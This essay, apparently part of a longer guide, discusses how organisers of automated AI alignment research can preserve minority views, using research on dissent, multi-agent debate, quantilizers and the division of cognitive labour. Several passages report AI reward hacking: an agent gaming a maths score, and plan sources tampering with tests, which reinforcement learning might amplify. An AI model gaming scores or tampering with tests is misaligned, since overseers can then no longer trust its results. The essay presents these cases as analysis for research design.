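The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that devil's advocates are a poor substitute for people who really disagree. In an early experiment, a devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people think of more support for their initial view. That experiment didn't settle what the advocate really thought, which might have mattered. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the position they argued, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. People came up with more and better solutions with the real dissenter than with any of the three advocates.

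The most surprising result is that a dissenter without the role did better than the sincere advocate, even though the advocate believed the argument and people knew it. An organiser who finds a researcher with a minority view should therefore ask for that researcher's opinion rather than make them the official opponent.

Nemeth told Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending, while meeting someone who believes something very different jolts them into rethinking the issue. She doesn't think the difference lies in the information. In *Minority Influence Theory* (2010), she writes that dissenters stimulate divergent thinking even when they are wrong. If so, a minority view can improve the work of researchers who never accept it.

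However, a 1990 review by the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy improved decisions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise report that groups in past studies did better with devil's advocacy than with expert advice and no organised conflict. They also did better with dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions.

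These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with real dissenters, while the research Schwenk reviewed compared devil's advocates with no organised conflict. Devil's advocates can be less effective than real dissenters and still be better than no organised conflict. Even the tendency to defend one's first view is compatible with better decisions, because a team that has to answer an objection may find and fix a bad assumption, improving its original plan without giving the alternatives any more consideration.

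It is less clear whether objections help more than a rival plan. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups that used objections (devil's advocacy) produced better assumptions than those that used a rival plan (dialectical inquiry), but took longer to produce their plans. The extra time would matter less to AI agents. Better assumptions help stress-test a plan, but someone still has to write down the rival plan for it to survive.

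### AI critics in human groups

Researchers have started to test AI devil's advocates on groups of people. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", to decide whom to promote or which contractor to hire. They told the seniors to be cautious and the juniors to be bold, and let the seniors decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o joined the chat and questioned the majority's view every eight messages. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also, without the seniors' knowledge, send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

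The AI's own counterarguments raised the juniors' satisfaction with the process from 3.79 out of 7 without AI to 4.92. The private channel, which was supposed to protect them, lowered it to 2.92, and their sense that they could safely disagree fell from 4.25 to 3.17. One reason is that some seniors dismissed whatever the AI wrote, so the juniors had to watch the group ignore their own ideas. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said.

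Neither version had much effect on what the groups decided. Across the whole experiment, the outcome matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), on a similar system, also reports that juniors felt less alone. This is useful if it keeps dissenting researchers in the group, but an organiser can't tell from a satisfaction survey whether their views affect the research.

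This evidence is limited because only 12 juniors tried each version of the AI, they argued for positions the researchers had given them, and GPT-4o is an old model. Seniors might take more notice of an AI with a record of good objections. For now, though, people with unpopular views about alignment should probably use AI to prepare their arguments and then make those arguments themselves, unless they have a strong reason to stay anonymous.

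### Whether a language model can be an authentic dissenter

An authentic dissenter holds the minority view, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for a language model to hold a view. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a workable definition for politics. A model has an ideology if it expresses relatively stable positions under repeated questioning, even if those positions come from correlations in its training data, without "anything resembling conviction". The same definition would work for views about alignment, and an organiser can apply it without knowing whether the model has experiences or cares about the outcome.

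The paper also warns that its results describe positions that models take in particular roles, such as voter or judge. This is a problem for any critic created by a prompt, because the model may stop dissenting when the role is removed. The fresh-copy test can show whether it does. A model that keeps objecting without the role instruction is an authentic dissenter in the behavioural sense.

Such dissenters may already exist among ordinary runs. Suppose an organiser asks 100 fresh copies for a verdict on a plan, and six reject it. Nothing in the prompt asked for objections, so theirs deserve a closer look than those of a copy told to object. The six rejections may still be random noise. To check, the organiser can give each one's reasons to ten new copies and reword the question. If most of those copies also reject the plan, the reasons have some force, but if only about one in twenty does,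 as before, they probably don't. This method will miss any view that the model never reaches unprompted. Finding those views requires training on other texts or recruiting a human dissenter.

Even an authentic AI dissenter might not have the effect that Nemeth found. Her explanation depends on how people react to someone who believes something different, and the seniors in Lee and colleagues' study gave less weight to an argument because it came from an AI. Whether AI listeners care about a critic's sincerity is a separate question, though researchers have at least measured how they react to an insincere critic.

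### Models that disagree without changing their answers

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, studied committees of two or three models that debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Some committees consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some of different GPT-5.6 models, and some of models from three developers. The models first answered alone, then replied to one another under a friendly instruction (look for common ground), a hostile one (stress-test each position and don't agree without a good reason) or no instruction about tone. After each reply, the model reported how much it agreed with its peer and which answer it now favoured.

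Tone greatly affected how much agreement models reported. Depending on the committee, models strongly agreed with their peers in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under the friendly instruction and in 9.5% to 19.3% under the hostile one. A separate model that read the replies without seeing these reports mostly judged the level of agreement the same way, so the arguments had changed along with the reported agreement. But the models rarely changed their answers, choosing the same option at the start of a debate and in their last turn in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

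Agreement between the models partly explains this stability. Without any instruction about tone, models strongly agreed with 64.7% to 92.4% of what their peers wrote, so many never met an opposing view. Qian therefore ran a second experiment, in which one model was privately told to argue against its peer's central conclusion. Among 300 recipients, 7.7% changed their answer, compared with 6.4% when the same debates continued naturally. That is about four extra changes, which could easily be chance. The recipients did become more argumentative, reporting that they leaned towards disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7%.

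The opposition also lowered one model's rating of its earlier reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 7, Qwen3.8-27B rated its earlier statement at 6.76 after reading neutral filler, 6.26 after a natural reply from its peer and 5.54 after forced opposition, though it still mostly kept its answer. Inkling, the only other model Qian could examine this way, barely changed on either measure.

If these results mean that models keep their answers when others argue with them, a model that holds a minority view won't easily lose it in debate. But models that hold the majority view are equally firm, and dissent that never changes anyone's answer can't correct a mistake. That matters less if the organiser wants to keep a view alive than if they want others to learn from it. If they want others to learn from it, vigorous disagreement in a transcript isn't evidence of success.

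Human groups can also be hard to persuade. Nemeth told Schlitz that in real juries, the final verdict matches the majority on the first ballot almost 90% of the time.

Positions should also be more stable on survey questions than on research questions. Survey questions have no correct answer, and every model in Qian's committees had the same information, so a critic could only rearrange considerations that the others already knew. In one debate that Qian describes, a model did switch, because its peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the question, which it had overlooked. Qian concludes that debaters need different information, environments or tools, and that mixing model families or forcing disagreement is no substitute, though this is still untested. A research critic can have all three, since it can rerun the analysis, look at data the team didn't use or build a counterexample.

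When questions have right answers, models can also be persuaded too easily. Qian cites earlier work in which models gave up correct answers after a debate partner pushed back with invalid arguments. So minority views may not be safe in other debates, even though they were safe in these. Results may also depend on details such as who replies to whom and what each agent remembers. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that most use similar designs out of convention, and that comparisons between studies are unreliable when such choices aren't reported.

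### Objections that don't need conviction

The best defence of assigned critics is that some objections are good whoever makes them. In *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, the philosopher Agnes Callard recalls persuading a class to ban devil's advocacy for the rest of the year because it undermines the trust that conversation needs. She didn't believe any of this and was playing devil's advocate herself. Her classmates had judged the argument either on its merits or on how she delivered it.

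In alignment research, anyone can check a red team's findings without knowing what its members believe. In the experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, an agent raised its mathematics score by ignoring the teacher and choosing the most common answer. That discredited the score, whether or not the person who found it wanted the method to work. An AI that has no convictions but can search patiently for such flaws is close to ideal for this work.

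This defence applies to more conceptual research than one might expect. A reader can often verify that an argument contradicts itself, that a key word changes meaning halfway through, or that a simple counterexample refutes a general claim. A critic who finds such a mistake has contributed something, whether or not the critic is sincere.

But many disputes about alignment are about how much weight a consideration deserves, such as whether human evolution is a useful guide to how AI training will turn out. An insincere critic is much less useful in these disputes. Someone who really rejects a view has usually found one or two objections decisive and set aside the rest, and that choice is informative. A model assigned to object can write thirty objections in the same confident tone, whether the claim is true or false.

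A team can test an assigned critic's objections to a disputed view by having the same critic attack a claim that the team has good reason to accept. The organiser then mixes the two sets of objections and asks people who don't know the critic's instructions to rate them. The objections to the disputed view carry some information if the raters find the objections to the well-supported claim clearly weaker, but if they rate both sets as equally strong, the critic is producing little more than plausible text.

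### Commissioning the steelman before the critique

Starting with the steelman makes sense because critics otherwise tend to attack the weakest version of a view. One copy of a model should write the steelman and other copies should criticise it, so that the copy making the case isn't also planning the rebuttal. The writing copy also needs the work of the view's proponents, and its instructions should be repeated in each session because models drift from assigned standpoints.

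Someone who holds the view should then grade the result blind. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed such a test in 2011, calling it the ideological Turing test. You pass if people who hold a view can't tell your statement of it from one written by a real believer. For an alignment agenda, a defender could read 20 pairs of short texts, each pair on a different question with one text by a model and one by a colleague, and pick the colleague's text in each. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 or more is good evidence that the model is missing something.

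A lower score is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because a defender who could spot the right text 60% of the time would reach 15 in only about one test out of eight. Defenders may also recognise a colleague's or a model's writing style, which can spoil the test. The organiser can have all the texts rewritten in one plain style, as long as their authors confirm that the content is unchanged.

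A model could also pass without making a strong case, by paraphrasing essays it had read in training or matching a colleague's mediocre argument. So at least half the questions should be recent objections that nobody has answered in print, and the defender should say after each text whether they would sign it and what they would add. If no defender is available, the best substitute is to hide some of the defenders' published replies and see whether the model can reconstruct them, but this is much less reliable because the model may have read them.

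The critics start only then. Each critic should have to name a result that would decide the matter and say beforehand what they would conclude if it did or didn't occur. Limiting each critic to three objections forces them to choose. The work should take longer than a chat. Nemeth told Schlitz that the investment firm Finchwood Capital, after deciding to buy a stock, has someone spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. She called this about as close as a group can get to authentic dissent without a dissenter. That is one expert's opinion about one firm, but an AI critic can easily do the equivalent of several days' work.

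Finally, the organiser should record what each critique changes. Before and after reading it, the team writes down how likely it thinks its plan is to work and which experiments it will run next. Some copies of the team should reconsider without a critique. In Qian's second experiment, 6.4% of models changed their answers without forced opposition, so crediting a critic with every change would overstate the critic's usefulness. If ten critiques in a row produce no more changes than reconsidering without one, the organiser should replace the critics, give them different evidence, or find a real dissenter.

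### An example: limiting how hard an AI optimises

Mild optimisation is a small agenda in alignment theory. Its supporters worry that an AI searching for the highest-scoring plan will find one that exploits a flaw in the score. They want AIs that do a task well without pushing the score as high as possible. One proposal is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor published in 2016. It takes plans from a trusted source, such as a model that imitates people, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. For example, q = 0.01 means the top 1%.

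This gives a simple guarantee. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q can make any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted source. For any kind of harm,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted source

If one in a million plans from the source would be catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a catastrophic plan.

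Suppose a model's first steelman says that quantilizers make powerful AI safe. A defender would refuse to sign it, because the proposal only limits how much riskier the AI can be than its source. The second draft makes the narrower claim and passes the blind test. Three critics and a red team then go to work, and the organiser's record might look like this:

| Finding | What decides it | What changes |
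|---|---|---|
| The guarantee weakens if the AI makes many separate choices. With q = 0.01, the factor is 100 for one choice and a million for three. | A calculation | The AI must choose whole plans instead of single steps |
| The source itself tampers with tests in 2% of its plans, and these score highest. The top 1% therefore consists entirely of tampering. | The red team's run, which anyone can repeat | The team raises q to 0.1 and looks for a cleaner source |
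| The AI may be too weak to be useful. | A comparison with an ordinarily trained model on 200 new coding tasks. The critic expects it to solve fewer than half as many honestly. | This becomes one of the team's next five experiments |
| Nobody has a trusted source of plans for tasks beyond human ability. | No available test. The critic would withdraw the objection if someone showed how to bound the risk of such a source. | The objection stays open, and the proposal covers only tasks that people can do |

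The first two findings would carry the same weight even if whoever wrote them privately favored quantilizers. The weight of the fourth depends more on who is objecting. A theorist who has spent years on the problem and thinks that no such source can exist gives the team more reason to worry than a model that raised the point because it had to produce a third objection.

The red team's finding is less damaging to the quantilizer once the prevailing approach is given the same test. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the top tenth of plans, which contains all of the 2% that tamper, so it tampers 20% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, so if tampering scores highest, the model could end up tampering nearly every time. Monitors could catch some of the tampering in either case. A team that red-teamed only the minority proposal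 would have seen the 20% and rejected it.

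## Choosing neglected agendas and deciding how much effort each gets

Criticising or steelmanning an agenda can only help once someone has decided to work on it. Mild optimisation, for example, gets considered once someone has put it on a list, found its papers and given it a budget. AI agents are unlikely to do this by themselves, since those in Anthropic's experiments tended to drift towards popular or high-scoring methods. For now, people have to choose which agendas to include and how much budget each gets.

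Curators choose which agendas get protected effort. They list existing agendas and judge which ones the field has neglected without refuting them. For each agenda they pick, they give the AI researchers its literature, ordered carefully because models rely heavily on the first paper in a list. They also appoint a person who understands the agenda well enough to notice when an agent has misread it. Finally, they decide how much effort the agenda gets and write down in advance what would end the support.

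### Finding candidates

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a good place to start. It organises about 800 links by agenda. Its compilers went through alignment preprints, all posts on the Alignment Forum (a site where researchers discuss such work) and a year of Twitter. A typical entry explains how the agenda is supposed to help, links to critiques, and names some of its researchers and funders. Many entries also estimate the number of full-time staff. The estimate is over 500 for training models to behave better by adjusting their outputs, and 10 to 50 for unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model. These numbers help a curator find small agendas, though some may be small because they need or deserve few people.

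The compilers acknowledge that they aren't specialists in most of the agendas, spent only about two hours on each entry, and used only public information. They tried to include early-stage ideas but admit that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone could already write a paper about. They also left out most work on slowing AI development, which some dissenters think matters more than anything in the catalogue. An agenda's absence from the catalogue is therefore no evidence that it lacks merit, and the missing agendas may need protection most.

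Funding is another reason to use more than one list. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the review and also funds some of the research it covers. Nothing suggests that this distorted the entries, but a curator could still check for gaps by asking ten people with unpopular views which agendas are missing, and by reading critiques of popular agendas, since critics often have an alternative in mind.

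### Neglected or refuted

An agenda can lose its supporters for reasons that aren't evidence against it, such as its founder changing jobs or nobody being able to turn it into a benchmark. A curator should therefore find out why people stopped working on it and, if the reason was a bad result, exactly what that result refuted. For example, Arb Research lists a post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into simpler features, on practical tasks. The team then gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. The results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders for those tasks, but much weaker evidence against other ways of reading a network's internal computations.

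Two historical cases show how hard the judgment can be. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) discusses Joseph Priestley, who kept defending the phlogiston theory of combustion after almost every other chemist had given it up. It also discusses Alexander du Toit, who defended continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that moving continents would take impossibly large forces. The phlogiston theory never recovered, but geologists accepted in the 1960s that continents move.

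A curator in 1930 couldn't have known that du Toit was right, but could have noticed that the objection was about what moved the continents and left the matching fossils and rocks on either side of the Atlantic unexplained. An agenda in that position faces an unanswered objection but hasn't failed a test of its main claim.

### What alignment researchers think is missing

In April 2024, AE Studio, a software consultancy that puts some of its profits into alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them with a post on the forum LessWrong and offered to donate $40 for each eligible response (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Respondents used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with statements such as "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment". They also rated whether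 current agendas give strong coverage of the space of plausible approaches. They then predicted how the community would rate the same statements.

Few respondents thought the field was on track or its agendas covered the plausible approaches. Even so, respondents found evaluations and interpretability the most promising directions, followed by practical methods for current models. They were less keen on having AI solve alignment, and least keen on theory.

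The survey is dated, because it predates most of the automated research described so far. Its respondents were also volunteers from one forum. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, although 18% led or helped to lead an organisation. People who agree that something is missing may also disagree about what it is, since each could think that the field neglects their own speciality.

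The ranking is even less useful for finding heterodox positions, because averages hide small groups of strong supporters. If one researcher in ten gives an agenda 5 out of 5 and the rest give it 1, it averages 1.4 and ranks below an agenda that everyone gives a 2. A curator would usually want to look at the first agenda. Berg and colleagues released the anonymised answers, so anyone can search them for splits like this.

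AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers accurately predicted how their community ranked research directions but misjudged some of its other views. They expected most colleagues to see alignment research and progress in AI capabilities as incompatible, but most didn't. A view can therefore seem heterodox only because people misjudge one another. An anonymous poll can reveal this, but funding may not. Among about 250 effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, the causes with the most funding matched what respondents thought others believed more closely than what respondents themselves believed.

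No newer survey seems to have repeated the question about coverage. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 research areas, each out of 5, and multiplied the two ratings to score each area's promise. Capability forecasting came first, and six of the top ten areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Some scores rest on very few people, with only four experts rating cyber-capability evaluations and nine rating the monitoring of AI agents. The formula also counts against neglected agendas, because an area that nobody has worked out how to study gets a low tractability rating. An area with an importance of 5 and a tractability of 2 scores 10, about half the leaders' scores.

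CaML, a group whose concerns include how advanced AI will affect animals, ran a smaller survey in 2026, mainly to start discussion. It presented 14 statements to 14 researchers and then to a wider community. The group wants research that tracks where alignment researchers disagree. Such research would help curators more than another ranking would.

### AE Studio's neglected-approaches programme

AE Studio runs a programme that looks for overlooked ideas and gives the people behind them engineers, research management and computing power. Its page *We do alignment work on neglected approaches* argues that each idea may have only a small chance of mattering, but enough of them make success much more likely. The company has an interest in this conclusion, since the same page recruits staff, invites funders and advertises to government buyers. The page also claims that fewer than one in ten alignment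 researchers think today's methods will solve the problem before AI reaches human level. That figure probably comes from the 2024 survey, so it describes the methods and opinions of that time.

The arithmetic behind the argument is sound if the ideas are independent. Twenty ideas with a 2% chance each have a 33% chance of producing at least one success. But if all twenty depend on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being true, the chance that any of them succeeds can't exceed 10%.

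AE Studio's ideas may well share an assumption. According to Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, the programme searches for "negative alignment taxes", methods that make a model both safer and more capable. AE Studio reasons that developers will keep such methods as they improve their models, whereas they might remove methods that reduce performance. This reasoning is sensible, but the search would exclude mild optimisation, which deliberately gives up some performance. It would also exclude anyone who thinks that making models more capable is the problem.

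The catalogue entry estimates that about 15 people work on the programme full time, and lists three papers. One is about self-other overlap, which trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways so that it deceives less. Another applies ideas from mechanics to language models, and the third studies models' reports of subjective experience. The programme has turned unusual ideas into papers that others can check. It is unknown whether any of this work will help with much more capable AI, or what the same people would have achieved on a popular agenda.

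### Kitcher's argument for dividing effort

Kitcher explains why a community should sometimes back an approach that all its members think is probably wrong. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by using X-ray images or by building models through guesswork. Everyone agrees that any one chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays. But if they all use X-rays and only guesswork can solve the problem, they never find the structure. They would have done better to assign some chemists to guesswork.

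Scientists can believe one theory while working on another, but Kitcher thinks this solves less than it seems to. Someone who simply wants to find the truth has reason to work on the theory most likely to be true, and working on the other makes sense only as part of a community that shares the work. He illustrates the problem with a "philosopher-monarch" who can decide what every scientist works on. No one has that power over human scientists, but someone who runs thousands of AI agents, which have no careers to protect, comes fairly close to having it.

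In Kitcher's simplest model, a method with n workers succeeds with probability

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and k is how quickly it responds to effort. Suppose there are N workers and two methods, and at most one method can work. The better method, with prospects p₁, should then get

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

workers, and the other should get the rest. If the formula gives n ≥ N, everyone should use the better method. Dividing the work makes sense when there are many workers, when the methods respond quickly, or when their prospects are similar.

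### How much a long shot should get

Suppose an organiser has 100 units of AI labour for two agendas. The favourite has a 40% chance of being the right one and the long shot has a 5% chance. The right agenda succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−units/20). If x units go to the favourite, the chance of success is

0.4 × (1 − exp(−x/20)) + 0.05 × (1 − exp(−(100 − x)/20))

At the best split, one more unit would add the same amount to either agenda:

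0.4 × exp(−x/20) = 0.05 × exp(−(100 − x)/20)

This gives x = 50 + 10 ln 8, so about 71 units go to the favourite and 29 to the long shot. The chance of success is 42.7%, up from 39.7% with everything on the favourite. The favourite is eight times as likely to be right but gets less than two and a half times as much labour, because the last 29 units would add only 0.9 percentage points there, compared with 3.8 on the long shot.

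The gain is larger when there are more long shots. If the organiser had five long shots with a 5% chance each, the best split would give about 10 units to each and 51 to the favourite, for a 46.6% chance of success.

Now suppose that research is ten times harder, with 200 in place of 20. The long shot gets nothing, because even the hundredth unit does more good on the favourite. But this changes as labour becomes cheaper:

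| Units of labour | Units for the 5% agenda | Success with the best split | Success with everything on the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| 400 | 0 | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| 500 | 42 | 36.9% | 36.7% |
| 1,000 | 292 | 42.7% | 39.7% |
| 2,000 | 792 | 44.8% | 40.0% |

The long shot should get no labour until the total reaches about 416 units, and half of every additional unit after that. An organiser who rightly rejected an agenda when labour was scarce may therefore be wrong to reject it a year later, even if there is no new evidence for it.

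Kitcher also asks whether ambition could divide the work without a monarch. If everyone wants a prize and those who use the winning method have an equal chance of getting it, some people will choose the less crowded method. In the first version of the example, however, all 100 researchers would stay on the favourite, because each has about a 0.40% chance of the prize there and would have a 0.24% chance after moving alone to the long shot. Kitcher notes that large groups can get stuck like this when a method needs several people to get going, and that laboratory directors can help by moving whole teams. A curator with a budget for agents can do the same.

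### Where the model fails

Even with cheap AI labour, experiments need chips and people have to check the results. If checking is the bottleneck, the units in the example should be hours of checking, and the first row of the table may still describe the organiser's situation. A thousand copies of one model may also be worth far fewer than a thousand units if they all misunderstand the agenda in the same way.

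Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. This is roughly true of a molecule's structure, but often false in conceptual alignment research, where the wrong agenda can also produce a convincing answer. Adding labour would then increase the number of convincing wrong answers. Neglected conceptual agendas therefore need capable human judges at least as much as they need agents.

Small budgets may also be useless. In Kitcher's second model, progress is slow until a method has enough workers, then speeds up and finally levels off. Suppose a method needs m workers to reach its full prospects. With n workers, up to m, it reaches the fraction

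3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³

of them. A tenth of the workers gives 2.8% of the prospects, and half gives 50%. If an agenda needs its own tools and training data before it can produce anything, it probably resembles this model more than the first. It is then better to support two agendas properly than to give ten a token budget.

The right answer may combine several agendas, or none of them may be right. The example leaves a 55% chance that neither agenda is right, and part of a curator's job is to look for others. The model also allows only one division of labour, whereas a real organiser can try an agenda briefly and then decide again.

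Nobody knows the probabilities either, and curators who share the majority's view will tend to put a minority agenda's chances too low. In the first version of the example, if they thought the long shot had a 0.5% chance when it really had 5%, they would give it 6 units, and the chance of success would be 1.7 percentage points below its best value. Treating a 0.5% agenda as a 5% one would lower the chance of success by only about 0.5 points. Moderately overestimating a minority agenda therefore does less harm than underestimating it, but only when labour is plentiful. In the version with slow progress, giving the long shot 29 of the 100 units would lower the chance of success from 15.7% to 12.6%.

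Philosophers have also criticised this kind of model. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of his research, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions and got qualitatively different behaviour. They were criticising the claim that competition for credit leads scientists to the best division of labour, so their criticism matters less to a curator who assigns agents directly. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) replied to Weisberg and Muldoon's own work in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, arguing that deliberately looking for novel approaches needn't be the best way to search. The reason to fund an unpopular agenda has to be that it might be right and that more effort would help, not that it is unpopular.

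Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, says that institutions help divide scientific work and that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice. An organiser can reassign AI agents in minutes, but training people to understand an agenda takes years, so the number of such people may limit how many agendas the organiser can support.

### Objections to protecting unpopular agendas

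Most unpopular ideas are wrong, and the example accounts for this by giving the long shot at most a 5% chance of success. But 5% is high for an idea picked at random. In the first version of the example, an agenda with less than about a 0.27% chance should get nothing, and plenty of unpopular ideas must fall below that. Curators therefore have to reject most of what people send them.

Curators also have their own orthodoxy. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, argues that alignment researchers came to accept almost any argument for building AI systems or working with AI companies, and that wanting to stay within networks of money and power made it hard to consider alternatives. It is a polemic, but it includes a useful example of how categories can leave out an agenda. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano contrasted aligning ordinary neural networks with approaches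 that depend on a deeper understanding of intelligence. The essay points out that a third option is to use such an understanding to align ordinary networks, which a curator working from Christiano's categories would have missed.

The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". A curator from mainstream machine learning at that time might have rejected every agenda in today's catalogue. Academics were right, though, to dismiss many other subjects that are still fringe.

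Finally, protected budgets attract weak work. People who can't compete for ordinary funding will apply, and others will describe ordinary projects as neglected. AE Studio's GRAM may be an example of the second problem. A US defence marketplace has cleared it for purchase, and its name refers to gradient routing. Arb Research lists that method under unlearning, which already has several large funders. AI makes the problem worse, because a language model can write a plausible new agenda in a few minutes. If curators have to read a thousand of these, they will start to judge them by style or by the applicant's reputation, and unknown dissenters will lose out again.

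### Admission and exit criteria

The following criteria are meant to answer these objections, though nobody has tested them as a set.

| To be admitted, an agenda needs | Why |
|---|---|
| A claim that supporters of the main agendas would deny | Keeps out ordinary work with a new label |
| A person who understands it and will spend time on it | Limits the flood of machine-written agendas |
| A reply to its best-known objection, or a plan for finding one | Removes ideas that have already failed |
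| A first result that the budget could produce, with predictions from supporters and critics | Gives everyone a way to tell whether the work is going well |
| The backing of one curator | Prevents the other curators from vetoing it |

The last criterion works only if the curators disagree with one another. At least one should hold a minority view, and each should have a limited number of places to give, so that backing a weak agenda leaves one fewer place for a stronger one. If more agendas qualify than the organiser can support, drawing lots is fairer than ranking them, because a ranking would again depend on the curators' preferences. For a conceptual agenda, the first result can be an argument or a counterexample.

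A trial needn't cost much in AI labour. Anthropic's nine-agent team cost $18,000. The person who understands the agenda may well cost more over a few months, but leaving them out to save money would be a false economy.

Support should end if

- the agents have made a faithful attempt, confirmed by someone who holds the view, and the result contradicts what its supporters predicted;
- two reviews in a row find no new result, argument or reply to an objection;
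- the person who understands the agenda leaves and nobody can replace them; or
- enough other groups take up the agenda that it no longer needs protection.

An agenda shouldn't lose support because it ranks low on a leaderboard or fails to persuade others. Each renewal should require something new, since otherwise a weak agenda can keep its support for years on promises alone. Someone other than the curator who backed the agenda should also review it.

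When support for an agenda ends, the curator should save the reading list, code and failed attempts, and write a sentence on what would justify starting again. For continental drift in 1930, this might have been "someone finds a force that could move continents". Agents can check a hundred such sentences against new papers every month, which takes far less effort than keeping a hundred agendas active. But this works badly for conceptual views that depend on someone who can answer new objections.

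Mild optimisation would probably qualify, because its supporters reject the usual aim of maximising a score and the critics in the earlier example made a testable prediction about coding tasks. The organiser could end support if that prediction holds at every setting the supporters propose, and could resume it if someone finds a trustworthy source of plans for tasks beyond human ability.

### Spreading a research portfolio automatically

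Curators can't read every proposal, so they may want software that notices when a whole community is getting the same advice. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, built such a system, called DivAlign, and tested it on profiles of 95 AI researchers. None of the five subfields they chose was alignment. ("Align" refers to how well an idea suits a researcher.)

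The problem appeared even in a small pilot, in which Claude Haiku suggested one direction to each of 24 researchers based on their biographies and paper titles. Two pairs of researchers got near-duplicate suggestions, all on measuring uncertainty in medical images, although each suggestion looked reasonable by itself.

DivAlign first writes a detailed profile of each researcher from up to 15 papers, covering how their work has developed, what they have built and which problems they left open. It then generates five ideas per researcher. A model scores each idea from 0 to 1 on whether the researcher could carry it out, could judge the relevant literature and would learn something from it, and the average is the idea's fit. Finally, the system assigns one idea at a time, always choosing the researcher and idea with the highest value of

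fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest idea already chosen

For example, an idea with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.66, so it ranks below an idea with a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.4, which scores 0.68.

Compared with a single suggestion based on biographies and titles, DivAlign lowered the average similarity between two researchers' ideas from 0.331 to 0.294, and the similarity between each idea and its nearest neighbour from 0.704 to 0.608. Giving each researcher the best-fitting of their five ideas lowered nearest-neighbour similarity only to 0.663, so taking the whole community into account helped. Doing so barely reduced fit, from 0.774 to 0.773.

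A stronger model didn't solve the problem. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the ideas instead of Haiku 4.5 and each researcher got the best-fitting one, the nearest-neighbour similarity rose from 0.663 to 0.689. Xu and colleagues suggest that the stronger model tends to produce polished ideas on a few likely themes. Portfolios also became more alike as the community grew from 20 to 95 researchers, so the problem may be worse with thousands of agents.

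The fit scores distinguish ideas meant for one researcher from ideas meant for another (0.765 against 0.594 in the pilot), but they seem much less reliable for choosing among one researcher's five ideas. Haiku and Sonnet picked the same best idea for only 29 of the 95 researchers (30.5%), while random picks would match 20% of the time. Keeping nearly all of the fit may therefore not have been difficult.

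The similarity figures come from embeddings, so a change in wording can register as a new idea. Human judgments give some support, since 16 AI researchers more often preferred DivAlign's portfolios for breadth, distinctness and quality in 64 blind comparisons. But the researchers compared these portfolios only with the single suggestions, so their preferences don't show how much the community-wide step contributed.

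For minority views, the system's main weakness is how it defines fit. Its scoring instructions give a low feasibility score to directions that would move an experimental researcher into pure theory. In a field with few theorists, DivAlign would suggest little theory, so it would reduce duplication but keep the existing balance between theory and experiment. The portfolio also can't include an agenda that the model didn't generate.

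A curator could adapt the method by replacing each researcher's profile with an agenda's reading list and standpoint, and by reserving places for the admitted agendas before the software assigns the rest. The penalty could then apply to agents that make similar predictions instead of to similarly worded ideas. Agents could reduce their penalty by making odd predictions they don't believe, so the organiser would have to score the predictions once the results came in.

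## Sharing findings and combining verdicts without erasing the minority

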